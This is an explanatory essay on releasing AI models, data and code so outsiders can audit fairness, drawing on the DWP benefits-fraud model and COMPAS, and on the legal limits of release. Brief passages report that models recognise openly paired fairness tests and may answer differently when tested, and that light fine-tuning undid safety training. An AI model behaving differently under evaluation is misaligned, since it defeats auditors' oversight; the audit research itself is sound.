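# Publishing AI models, datasets and code so that outsiders can check their fairness, and the limits set by copyright, licensing and data protection

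## Why AI systems are published for outside fairness checks

Banks, employers and public bodies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Such a system can be right most of the time and still treat some groups worse than others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that raises a lender's profit while turning away creditworthy minority applicants. A fairness audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently, by a stated measure. Developers can run one in-house, but anyone else, such as a researcher, a journalist, a regulator or a person the system has turned down, first needs something to test. Some developers post their files in an open repository, a public website such as GitHub or Hugging Face where anyone can download them, but many post only some of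 their files or none.

### The files, and how unfairness gets into them

Since 2021, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to estimate the probability that a request for a Universal Credit advance is fraudulent. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes, and applicants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools, the riskiest requests go to an official, who approves or declines them without knowing that the model picked them out. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

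The dataset behind such a model is a collection of examples used to train or test it. Here, the examples are past requests, each with details of the claim and what an official decided. The source code is the program's human-readable instructions, including those that prepare the dataset and train the model. The weights are the numbers the model has learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the code that runs them can score a new claim.

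Unfairness can enter through any of these. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, warns that training a model treats the past human judgements in its dataset as correct. Suppose officials used to check foreign applicants more closely than British ones. They would have caught more foreign fraudsters even if both groups cheated equally often, and a model trained on that record would rate foreigners as riskier. A model trained on too few examples of a group also makes more mistakes about its members.

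The source code contains the builders' choices, above all the choice of what to predict. Leslie and colleagues describe a case, from research by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which hospital administrators used past medical costs to identify the patients with the greatest need for care. Patients from racial minorities had faced more obstacles to getting care, so their costs were lower than those of equally sick patients from the majority, and the model scored them as healthier. This could have happened even if every cost figure in the dataset was correct. Builders of a benefits model make a similar choice if they count every refusal by an official as a case of fraud.

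A model's weights can hold a bias that is hard to spot in the training data or code. In training, a model may come to rely on a detail that tracks ethnicity or nationality, such as a postcode. Deleting the trait itself from the dataset is therefore ineffective, as *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* (Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) notes. Developers also often train several candidate models, and the one with the best overall accuracy may be the worst for a minority.

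### Measuring unequal treatment

An auditor compares groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, sex, disability or religion. The simplest comparison uses the selection rate, the share of each group that the model selects. People want to be selected in hiring but not in fraud detection. The false positive rate is the share of people the system flagged among those for whom the predicted event did not happen. For the benefits model, that is the share of honest claimants who come under suspicion. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

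These measures can disagree about the same model. In the invented figures below, two groups make a thousand claims each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
| Claims flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flags that are right | 100 | 50 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 10% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 800, or 12.5% | 50 of 900, or 5.6% |

The model catches half the fraud in each group, and a flag is equally trustworthy in both. Yet an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to attract one. The cause is arithmetic. Write *b* for the share of a group's claims that are fraudulent, *t* for the share of fraud the model catches and *p* for its precision. Then:

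false positive rate = *t* × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

If *t* and *p* are the same for both groups and *b* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the model produces no false positives. Someone therefore has to choose which measures should be equal across groups. This choice was central to the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a US tool for scoring defendants, in which journalists and the vendor each had a measure that supported their position.

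### Why a developer's own report may not settle the matter

DWP assessed the fairness of its own benefits model in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), comparing how often the model flagged each group (the selection rate) and how often those flags were right (precision). Between April 2024 and March 2025 the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and officials upheld the flags about equally often (a ratio of 0.97). The results were worse for claimants aged 55 to 65. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and the flags were right only 0.58 times as often. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", noting that an official always decides and that a wrongly flagged claimant typically waits one extra day. It also promised to retrain the model.

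DWP did not report a false positive rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If the model flags one group 2.27 times as often, and about the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, it wrongly flags members of that group about 2.27 times as often. The department estimates that fraud accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million paid that year. Nearly everyone in both groups was therefore honest, and an honest foreign claimant was at least about twice as likely to be flagged as an honest British one. Readers who care most about wrongful suspicion would be unlikely to consider this a minimal concern.

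The choice of groups to test matters as much. DWP tested only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. It also reported on nationality but held that this is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race, as set out by Leslie and colleagues, includes it. An internal analysis from February 2024, which a legal charity obtained through a freedom of information request, had also covered disability and marital status. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that this analysis found significant disparities for every characteristic it examined. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reports that Amnesty International has told Parliament the department may have built systems that are "untestable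 for discrimination".

Results also depend on the test set, the examples on which the developer measures the model. Leslie and colleagues describe a tool that screens speech for signs of Alzheimer's disease, built from recordings of native English speakers, mostly from one region. It gave false alarms when doctors elsewhere used it on people with other accents. A test set drawn from the same region would not have exposed the fault. When a group is small, tests can also suggest discrimination where there is none. DWP's model flagged claimants over 65 at 49 times the rate of the comparison group, but these claimants made up 0.1% of the data, and Ferrara warns that standard measures often register noise as discrimination in groups of that size.

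A developer can make a system look fair by choosing what to test and report. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to do this: adding or dropping sensitive attributes until a given measure looks good, or trying many measures and reporting the most favorable one. A critic can likewise make a fair system look discriminatory by running many tests. If the critic tests it on a thousand random attributes at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, about fifty will seem to show discrimination. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, but a reader can apply it only if the developer discloses how many tests it ran.

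Developers' reporting can be thin even when nobody is cheating. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored what developers of 186 general-purpose models disclosed at release about bias, privacy and five other social effects, and compared it with 248 later sources, most of them independent. On a scale from 0 to 3 for detail, the developers averaged 0.77 and the outsiders 2.64. Some of that gap comes from selection, since the team found the outside studies by searching for work on these topics. The scores also measure detail rather than soundness. The team's interviews are harder to dismiss. One employee of a commercial developer said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate, and added that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or meet a legal demand. Individual developers'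 reporting on bias has tended to shrink from one model to the next, though the average rose again in the last quarter studied.

### What outsiders can do with published files

With the dataset and source code, an outsider can repeat the developer's test and check whether the results match. They can also retrain the model to see how much of a result was due to chance. Alvarez and colleagues cite work that retrained models on different samples of the same data and found that many individual predictions were arbitrary. Once the researchers accounted for this, most of the standard test cases for unfairness looked close to fair. A finding that a system is fair or unfair should therefore not rest on a single training run, and only someone with the dataset and code can do another.

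Outsiders can also test groups that the developer left out. A research team with claims data that recorded ethnicity could use the benefits model's weights to make the comparison that DWP says it cannot make. One team can also compare several models on the same test, whereas each developer's report would use its own. However, Reuel and colleagues found that independent evaluators concentrate on well-known American and Chinese models and leave many others unexamined, so a published model may still go unchecked.

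Published files can give a person contesting a decision evidence they could not otherwise get. Discrimination cases generally depend on whether the protected trait caused the bad treatment, and Alvarez and colleagues note that models seldom provide such causal knowledge. With the weights, a claimant's lawyer could at least change one detail of the claim, run it again and see whether the score changes. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 8*, written about tools that score criminal defendants, also makes the democratic argument that such tools embody public policy and should be as open as any law. It adds that much of the technical research on fairness in the preceding two years grew out of one published dataset, on COMPAS.

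### The case against publication

Privacy is the most serious objection, because the people in a dataset did not choose to be part of an audit. Benefit records describe illness, income and family life, and removing names may not hide people's identities if other details can be matched with outside sources. Supporters of openness accept this objection. Partnership on AI suggests contracts that limit what recipients may do with sensitive data and require them to delete it afterwards. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) likewise does not call for full release of training data. It accepts samples, synthetic data or gated access, where people must identify themselves, get approval or accept terms before they receive the data.

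Another objection is that publication lets rivals download data and models without paying to collect the data or train the models. A firm that expects this may build less or keep its next system secret.

Publishing a model's details can also help people game it. In its register entry, DWP withheld the model's architecture, its datasets and the scale of its use under an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention of crime. The worry is reasonable for a fraud model, since applicants who know which answers raise the score can easily change some of them. It is a weaker reason to withhold error rates by group, which are of little use to a fraudster. Yet the department at one time withheld those as well. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticises a report that mentioned a fairness analysis and its reassuring verdict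 without giving the results. Trendall adds that nobody can appeal against a gap in the register, as they could against a refused freedom of information request.

One way to guard against gaming is to have a model inspected confidentially, as happened with this one. In IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the body that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK reports that officials showed it classified material. This satisfied it that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model, and it closed the case. Because it could not publish the details, the public cannot tell how it reconciled this finding about the model's inputs with the ratio of 2.27, which describes the outputs.

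People worry more about misuse of general-purpose models than of a benefits classifier. Anyone who downloads the weights of a capable model can use it to cause harm, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) concedes that some of this harm will be impossible to prevent, but argues that open models have led research on safety and fairness, and that they should be judged by the risk they add compared with closed models. Writers and photographers also object, because a dataset may contain their work without their consent and every download makes another copy.

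A more modest objection is that outsiders may not need the files. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to put inputs into a system and read its outputs as the minimum for an audit, and argues that this alone yields concrete evidence about how the system behaves. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the findings depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers without fixing the flaw.

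### Who can forbid a release

A developer who wants to publish a model, dataset or code may not have the right to do so. Four bodies of law apply to these files, and they protect different people.

Copyright first belongs to a work's author or, for work done on the job, usually to the employer. It arises without registration and forbids others to copy, adapt or distribute the work without permission, subject to exceptions that vary by country. It covers original expression, such as source code, articles and photographs, but not facts. A bare list of claim dates and amounts may therefore have little or no protection, even though the program that reads it is well protected. Copyright can also affect fairness long before release. The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski has argued that it steers developers towards biased training data.

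A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, and each can enforce it against the other. Between them, it can restrict more than copyright does. For example, a company that buys records from a data broker may have promised not to pass them on, even if the records contain only facts. An online service's terms may forbid users to copy its data or publish test results.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret. The law protects it as long as its holder, normally the business that controls the information, takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can take legal action against a person who steals the secret or who reveals it in breach of a duty of confidence, such as an employee or a contractor, but generally not against someone who works out the same thing independently. Publication permanently ends the protection, so firms that would license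 their source code to a customer may still refuse to publish it.

Data protection law gives rights to the people whom the data describe. Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies in the EU and in a British version in the UK, an organisation needs a lawful basis for anything it does with personal data, including publishing them. In the Turing workbook, the UK's regulator says that organisations should use personal data only in ways that people would reasonably expect. A developer may own the copyright in a dataset, have no obligations to contractors and be willing to disclose its trade secrets, but still have no right to publish the dataset. The rules are strictest for data about traits such as ethnicity, health and religion, and Alvarez and colleagues point out that fairness audits often need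 these data.

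## What each kind of released file lets an outsider check

Clearing the rights in a file takes time and money, and few developers can clear every file they hold, so they need to know which files an outsider would use and for what. For the most common fairness questions, the most useful file is a record of past decisions, not a part of the AI system. It has one row per person, giving the system's score, the person's group and what the person later did.

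### Past decisions and their outcomes

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists tested its scores for racial bias in 2016 without having the software. Florida has strong open-records laws, so they asked the sheriff of Broward County for the scores and received those of all 18,610 people scored there in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the court clerk's website, and matched the people to the records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years.

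COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low. The journalists counted scores of 5 or higher as flags because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. The counts below cover people the journalists believed they could follow for two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
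| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696, or 51% | 966 of 2,454, or 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795, or 45% | 349 of 1,488, or 23% |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174, or 63% | 505 of 854, or 59% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (805 + 990), COMPAS had given 805, or 45%, a medium or high score. Of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, it had given 349, or 23%, such a score. Black defendants who did not reoffend were therefore nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been scored medium or high. COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

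Precision is the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. Of the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 1,369 reoffended, or 63%. Of the 854 white defendants it flagged, 505 did, or 59%. A flag was about equally reliable for both groups, so Northpointe could call the same scores fair on this measure. The journalists' own figures gave the company some further support, since the scores ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups.

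The formula in the previous section splits the gap into three factors. Dividing the Black figure by the white figure gives 1.38 for the share of reoffenders the tool catches, 0.85 for the number of wrong flags per right one, and 1.63 for the odds of reoffending. Multiplied together, these give the observed ratio of 1.91. The difference in recorded reoffending is the largest factor. If precision and the catch rate had been equal for both groups, COMPAS would still have flagged Black non-reoffenders 1.63 times as often as white ones. More files from Northpointe could not have settled which measure ought to be equal.

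An outsider who has the individual rows can also vary the analysis. When the journalists counted only high scores as flags, Black non-reoffenders were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. They also found that, among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, so an official who reads the score the same way for both sexes will overestimate the risk from women. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

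Outsiders can also use the counts to estimate how much of a gap could be due to chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, the 21-point gap in false positive rates has a margin of error of about 3 points. The 4-point gap in precision has a margin of about 4 points, so it may be due entirely to chance.

Records of this kind can also show what officials do with a score, which nobody could learn from the tool itself. Partnership on AI points to court data from Kentucky, which let a researcher study what happened after the state adopted a different risk tool, the PSA.

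### Faults in the records

The COMPAS records had faults, some of which went unnoticed for years. The journalists checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that they had matched about 4% to the wrong criminal record, mostly because of misspelt names and wrong birth dates.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces an error in ProPublica's dataset to a cutoff date. The journalists had dropped non-reoffenders whom they could not follow for two years, but had not applied the same rule to reoffenders. The dataset therefore included too many reoffenders, which made the reoffending rate 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. But precision, the share of flagged people who reoffended, would fall from 61% to about 52% if COMPAS had flagged the surplus reoffenders as often as the rest.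 The journalists' main finding survived, but the flags were less reliable than the published figure suggested. Many researchers had used the dataset by then, but the paper found no sign that they had looked closely for such mistakes.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises objections from Bao and colleagues that no correction can remove. The reoffending column does not measure what it is supposed to, and there is no reliable record to check it against. The race column also contains errors, and other columns that researchers use as inputs are racially biased. The selection of cases may distort the sample further. For example, the journalists counted jail bookings, which depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes, and took each person's race from the sheriff's office.

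*Beyond Incompatibility* still reports results on the COMPAS data, but only as a technical comparison with earlier work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, relays the stronger advice that researchers should not demonstrate new methods on COMPAS at all, because results without context may mislead the debate on criminal justice. The data are more suitable for auditing COMPAS itself, because they contain the tool's real scores. But a "false positive" in such an audit means only that the county had no record of a new booking, and readers should interpret the 45% and the 23% that way.

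Decision records are weakest on causes. Holding prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex constant, ProPublica found Black defendants 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, which suggests that race, or something close to it, affects the result. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, dispute this. They partly reconstructed the formula from the scores and concluded that it does not depend on age in a straight line, although its creator had stated that it does. Once they subtracted a curved effect of age, the scores no longer necessarily depended on race. In their view the journalists had gone wrong by assuming a straight line. (The published regression in fact sorts people into three age bands, which is also crude.)

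They also built a model that uses only a defendant's age and found it as unfair as COMPAS by the journalists' measure. So a gap in false positive rates is not evidence that the builder used race, though the people wrongly flagged more often may not care much how the gap arose.

Anyone with the formula could check how it uses age and whether it uses race. Northpointe told ProPublica only the basics, such as that education and employment count, and withheld the calculations as proprietary, so Rudin and colleagues could only hypothesize about the formula. They conclude that openness is a kind of fairness in itself, because it lets defendants and the public check the calculation behind a score.

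### Test data

Records of decisions and outcomes exist only for systems already in use. Before a system is in use, an auditor has to rely on a test set, whose examples come with known answers.

An outsider who has the developer's test set but not the system can count how many members of each group the set contains and judge whether its reference answers deserve trust. For the Alzheimer's screening tool described earlier, checking where the speakers came from would have been enough to raise a doubt. The outsider cannot calculate an error rate, because the set does not contain the system's answers.

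A developer can fix this with little effort by publishing the model's score for each test example, along with the person's group. The outsider then has the same kind of table the journalists had for COMPAS and can apply any measure or cutoff. This makes it much harder for a developer to mislead people by reporting only the most flattering measure, but it does not help if the developer chose flattering test examples.

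An outside test set avoids that problem. An auditor can run the same examples through several companies' systems, as the Gender Shades study did with photographs of faces. But a public test set loses its value if developers train on it, because a model may then score well by memorizing the answers. Casper and colleagues note that auditors with access to the training data can guard against this.

### Training data

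Outsiders can search training data for the source of unfair treatment. For the benefits model in the previous section, they could check whether officials had refused foreign applicants more readily than British ones with similar claims. In datasets of text and images, they can look for abuse and stereotypes. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material earlier users had overlooked.

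An outsider cannot tell from a dataset alone whether the finished model is fair, because developers may correct for the data's faults, and a model trained on balanced data may still be unfair. Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data requires access to both. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) shows one way to do this with OLMo3-7B, a language model with published training data. The method estimates how strongly each training document influences the model's answers on a test. Estimates for single documents are too noisy to use, so the study sorts documents into 576 bins by format and topic and adds up the influence in each. The most influential bins for questions about social situations differed from those for questions about science. As a check, the study made the model "unlearn" influential topics, such as literature for the social questions, and its score on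 the matching test fell by more than when it unlearned random material. The paper describes this check as partial, and it studied abilities rather than bias, but an auditor could use the same method to look for the texts that contribute to a stereotype.

Outsiders need more than a model's weights to trace its behaviour to individual training examples. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute that develops the OLMo models, reported that the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual examples from a late stage of training. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from that training.

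An outsider who also has the training code can retrain the model to check whether its results were due to chance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on the COMPAS records had radically different error rates for each group, but averaging them left a gap of only 1.8 to 3 percentage points in false positive rates. This does not show that COMPAS was fair, because these were new models and the 21-point gap came from Northpointe's scores.

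Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, use such retraining to measure risk. They draw a random sample of rows from the dataset, allowing repeats, and split it into a training part and a checking part. They train models on further random samples of the training part and measure how unfair each model is on the checking part. Repeating this many times gives a range of unfairness instead of one figure. An auditor with only the finished model can estimate how much the result depends on the choice of test cases, but not how much it depends on how the developer chose and fitted the model. Retraining is practical for a model that scores benefit claims, but few outsiders could afford to retrain a large language model.

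### Source code

Calls for openness often begin with the source code. If a programmer wrote the rules by hand, as in a formula that calculates a benefit payment from income and family size, the code contains the whole decision rule, and an expert can look for the lines that disadvantage a group. When a system learns from data, part of the rule comes from that data and is not written in the code. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

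"Accountable Algorithms" gives several reasons why publishing source code is not sufficient. Laypeople cannot read code, and experts often fail to predict from reading a program what it will do. In machine learning, the code sets out the method of learning but not the rule that the system learned. Publication also does not show a person whether the agency used the published rule in their case. This problem is worst when decisions involve chance. In the lottery for US diversity visas, a corrupt official could rerun the program until the people they favoured won, and nobody could detect this from the code, the inputs and the results. Some systems also update themselves after every decision, so a published version is out of date after the next one.

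The claim that disclosure is not necessary rests on cryptography. Before it decides any cases, an agency can publish a commitment, a short string of characters computed from its rule. The string does not reveal the rule, but the agency cannot later pass off a different rule as the original. The agency can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince outsiders that it applied this rule to a given case, still without revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity, which means that the agency fixes one rule in advance, applies it to everyone, and has no control over any random input.

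An agency could meet that standard with a discriminatory rule if it applied the rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues accept this, but add that the same tools can enforce some substantive limits, such as a ban on using race as an input, though postcodes could still stand in for race. The tools also work far better in a system designed for them than in one already running, so they offer little help to people whom an older system has scored.

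The COMPAS case supports, within limits, the claim that code is neither necessary nor sufficient for checking fairness. Journalists measured the risk score's error rates by race without seeing Northpointe's code. The code alone would not have been enough to measure them, because it contains no record of who reoffended. But without the formula, outsiders could not settle how age and race affected the score.

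Code is also the best place to look for mistakes in data preparation. An outsider can see which rows the developer dropped, what counted as fraud or reoffending, and what threshold triggered a flag. The journalists' missing cutoff date was one such mistake.

### Weights, and what queries miss

Developers sometimes cite the limits of source code as evidence when arguing for giving auditors less access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Kroll and colleagues do not support it either, since they rank checking inputs and outputs as the least powerful method available.

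Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries may prove that a system discriminates by finding an input that makes it do so. Finding no such input is only weak evidence that the system is fair, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. The auditor also can't tell from queries which part of a system is responsible. If a company has put a filter on a biased model to block its worst answers, the auditor sees only the combined result. That makes it hard to advise on a repair, and a developer who just trains the model on the failed examples may leave the underlying problem in place.

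An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for failures systematically. They can also train the model a little further to see whether unwanted behaviour returns. Developers often suppress such behaviour late in training, and Casper and colleagues cite work in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safeguards.

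With the weights, the auditor can also look inside the model. Suppose they want to know whether a language model adjusts its answers to suit users' politics. With queries alone, they can only collect cases in which it treats conservatives and liberals alike. With the weights, they can record the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation and train a simpler program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to act on. The same test would work for ethnicity or sex. Success is less conclusive, because a model may contain information that it does not use. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are still imperfect.

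*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that queries work on any kind of model, carry less risk for the developer than stronger forms of access, and show how the system would behave in practice. A downloaded model may lack the filters, instructions and cutoffs of the product people use. But a downloaded copy stays the same, while a company can change the model behind its website at any time, so only the copy lets a second auditor repeat the first one's work exactly.

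Even the most skilled auditor cannot check everything from the weights alone. Casper and colleagues treat access to the developer's data and access to its methods as separate from access to the model, because an auditor cannot recover either from the model. Without real cases and their outcomes, an auditor can use the weights to compare how the model scores two groups, but cannot tell which scores were wrong.

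### Documentation

Auditors also need information that none of these files contain. Documentation can show who labelled the training examples, what the developer meant the system to do, which tests the developer ran, and whether an official reviews each result. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor who learns that a system was trained on the judgements of an unrepresentative group knows which biases to look for. Reports of internal tests save auditors from repeating work and show how the developer responded to unfavourable findings. Auditors learn far less from a short summary sheet than from the full records of training and testing.

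Documentation can be unreliable because the developer writes it. Rudin and colleagues argue, for example, that Northpointe, the creator of COMPAS, misdescribed how the tool uses age. Readers should check a document's claims against another file, but for some facts, such as the reason for a design choice, the document may be the only source.

### Both arguments applied to a language model

Suppose an employer uses a language model to choose between job applicants. The model's source code describes how to train a network on text and contains no rule about hiring, so Kroll and colleagues' argument fully applies.

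An auditor who can query a model can check more. The usual method is to submit the same application twice, changing only the name or another sign of the applicant's group. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that did this with GPT-4 and found differences in its recommendations and tone. Tests of this kind can also detect differences in how a model words its answers. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a LLaMA model never refused a request, whatever the user's identity, so counting refusals alone would have shown no difference between groups. But GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men, and the emotional tone of LLaMA's answers varied across groups.

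An audit's result can depend on how the auditor presents the queries. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that models classified 89% of openly paired profiles as fairness tests, but only 2% of disguised pairs and none of the profiles sent singly. They also classified 89% of pairs that differed only in an irrelevant detail as fairness tests, so the classification may depend more on the format than on the content. This weakens the claim that queries capture normal behaviour, since a model might answer differently when it detects a test.

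Settings matter too. In an exploratory rerun of two models, switching on step-by-step reasoning cut the gap in hiring ratings from 0.075 to 0.009, although the margins of error overlap. The auditor therefore needs documentation of the settings the employer uses.

Ai2's *FairStress*, a benchmark from October 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to learn more from a model's answers to queries. It has 300 scenarios in 29 domains, including hiring, lending, healthcare and housing. Each scenario asks a model to choose between two candidates for something such as an engineering job or the last unit of a scarce medicine. One candidate is clearly stronger in some scenarios, while in others the two are hard to compare. The prompt may omit the candidates' identity, hint at it, suggest it through a name or state it outright.

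The benchmark then adds a persuasive statement, such as a claim that a senior leader has privately recommended candidate B, and checks whether the model changes its decision. Each statement has a counterpart favouring the other candidate. The combinations produce more than 13 million test cases, or over 40,000 per scenario, and a subset of 50,000 is used for quicker tests.

Without demographic information, the models chose the stronger candidate at nearly the same rate in mirrored versions of a scenario, and split about evenly when neither was stronger. Their behaviour became less symmetric as identity became more explicit. Even where the final choices looked fair, Ai2 found differences in how models defended and explained them. The same argument could be more or less likely to change a decision depending on which group it favoured. An employer who checked only the first answer would miss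 this difference, which could affect an applicant if a manager pushed back on the model's choice.

Some people would not call all of these differences unfair. Ai2 asks for equal treatment in every respect, but acknowledges that someone who wants to make up for past discrimination might favour a minority candidate when all else is equal. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' stated reasons tend not to match their actual reasoning, so the explanations are not a reliable guide to why a model chose as it did. Unequal explanations are still harmful in themselves, because an applicant may have to rely on one to contest a rejection.

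The benchmark supports both sides of the dispute over access. Ai2 tested closed models from the Claude and GPT families alongside open-weight ones, so careful queries can uncover unequal treatment that a simple swap of names would miss. But even 13 million cases contain only the arguments its designers thought of. Ai2 also found group differences in models' internal activity, which an outsider can examine only with the weights or something close to them. It also compared models at several stages of training, which outsiders can do only if the developer has released earlier versions. Casper and colleagues are right that queries cannot rule out discrimination, but an auditor who only needs to prove that it happens can often do so without the weights.

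### Matching the question to the release

The table lists the smallest release that would normally be enough to answer each question. "Query access" means outsiders can send inputs to the system and read its outputs, without receiving any file.

| Fairness question | Smallest sufficient release |
|---|---|
| Does the system select one group more often? | Number of people and number selected, by group |
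| Does it wrongly flag one group more often, and are its flags equally reliable? | Counts of decisions and outcomes, by group |
| Would another cutoff or measure change the verdict? | Individual scores, outcomes and groups, from real cases or a test set |
| Did the developer test on enough people from each group? | Test data with group labels, or counts by group |
| Does changing only a person's apparent group change the result? | Query access |
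| Does a language model defend or explain its choices differently by group? | Query access and a set of paired prompts |
| How does a handwritten formula use age, race or postcode? | The formula, or the source code that contains it |
| Does a learned model hold information about a person's group? | Weights and the code to run them |
| Did the training examples carry over past discrimination? | Training data with group labels, and documentation of who labelled them and how |
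| Did the developer drop the wrong rows or choose a poor target? | Source code for preparing the data, and a description of each column |
| Is an unfair result an accident of one training run? | Training data and training code |
| Which training examples lie behind an unfair behaviour? | Weights, training data and training code |
| Did the agency apply one fixed rule to everyone? | A commitment published in advance and a proof for each decision, with no file |
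| Do officials follow the scores equally for all groups? | Scores and officials' final decisions, by group |

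## Copyright in training data, test data and model weights

Many of the files that auditors want contain other people's work. The photographs in a face recognition test set belong to photographers or their agencies, and the text used to train a language model belongs to many writers and publishers. A developer can give permission only for what it owns, such as its code and labels. Lawyers still dispute who, if anyone, owns the weights. Tables of past decisions raise fewer copyright problems because they consist mostly of facts. However, in the EU and the UK, a separate database right lets anyone who invested substantially in collecting or checking a set of facts stop others from copying or republishing large parts of it.

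### Copying, training and republishing

Suppose a university team wants to know whether image-captioning models describe women and men at work differently. It downloads 50,000 news photographs, trains a model on some of them and tests several models on the rest. It then posts the whole collection so that others can repeat the study. Each step needs its own legal basis. Downloading copies every photograph. Training makes further copies, at least in the computer's memory, while the program extracts patterns from the photographs. Posting makes the photographs available to the public, so someone who would have paid the news agency for one can download it from the team's page instead.

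Copyright law may allow someone to copy works and train a model on them but still forbid publishing the copies. Google scanned millions of library books without asking their authors, and in 2015 a US appeals court found this lawful, because Google used the scans to build a search engine and showed readers only short snippets. The ruling did not entitle Google to post the books. A company that trains models in private can work within that limit, but it is a bigger problem for auditors, because others cannot repeat an audit if they cannot get the test photographs.

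### How copyright can contribute to bias

Legal scholars had largely ignored the connection between copyright and biased AI until Levendowski (2018) described it in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*. Training takes a large number of works, and a US court can award up to $150,000 for each one that a developer wilfully infringes. She argues that few developers can afford that risk, so they use material whose owners are unlikely to sue, which she calls "biased, low-friction data".

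In a 2019 Jotwell review of Levendowski's article, the copyright scholar Michael Carroll picks out three examples of data that carry little copyright risk but may be biased. The first is a set of 1.6 million emails written by employees of Enron, a failed energy company, which a US regulator released in 2003. The emails are technically under copyright, but nobody expects the employees to sue, so researchers use them to teach programs how people write email, although one company's staff are hardly typical. The second is old books, which are free to use if they came out before a cutoff year (1923 when Levendowski wrote, 1931 now) but carry the language of their time. The third is Wikipedia, whose licence lets anyone reuse its text. Most of its contributors are men, and Levendowski argues that this affects which facts about women the entries include and how they describe them.

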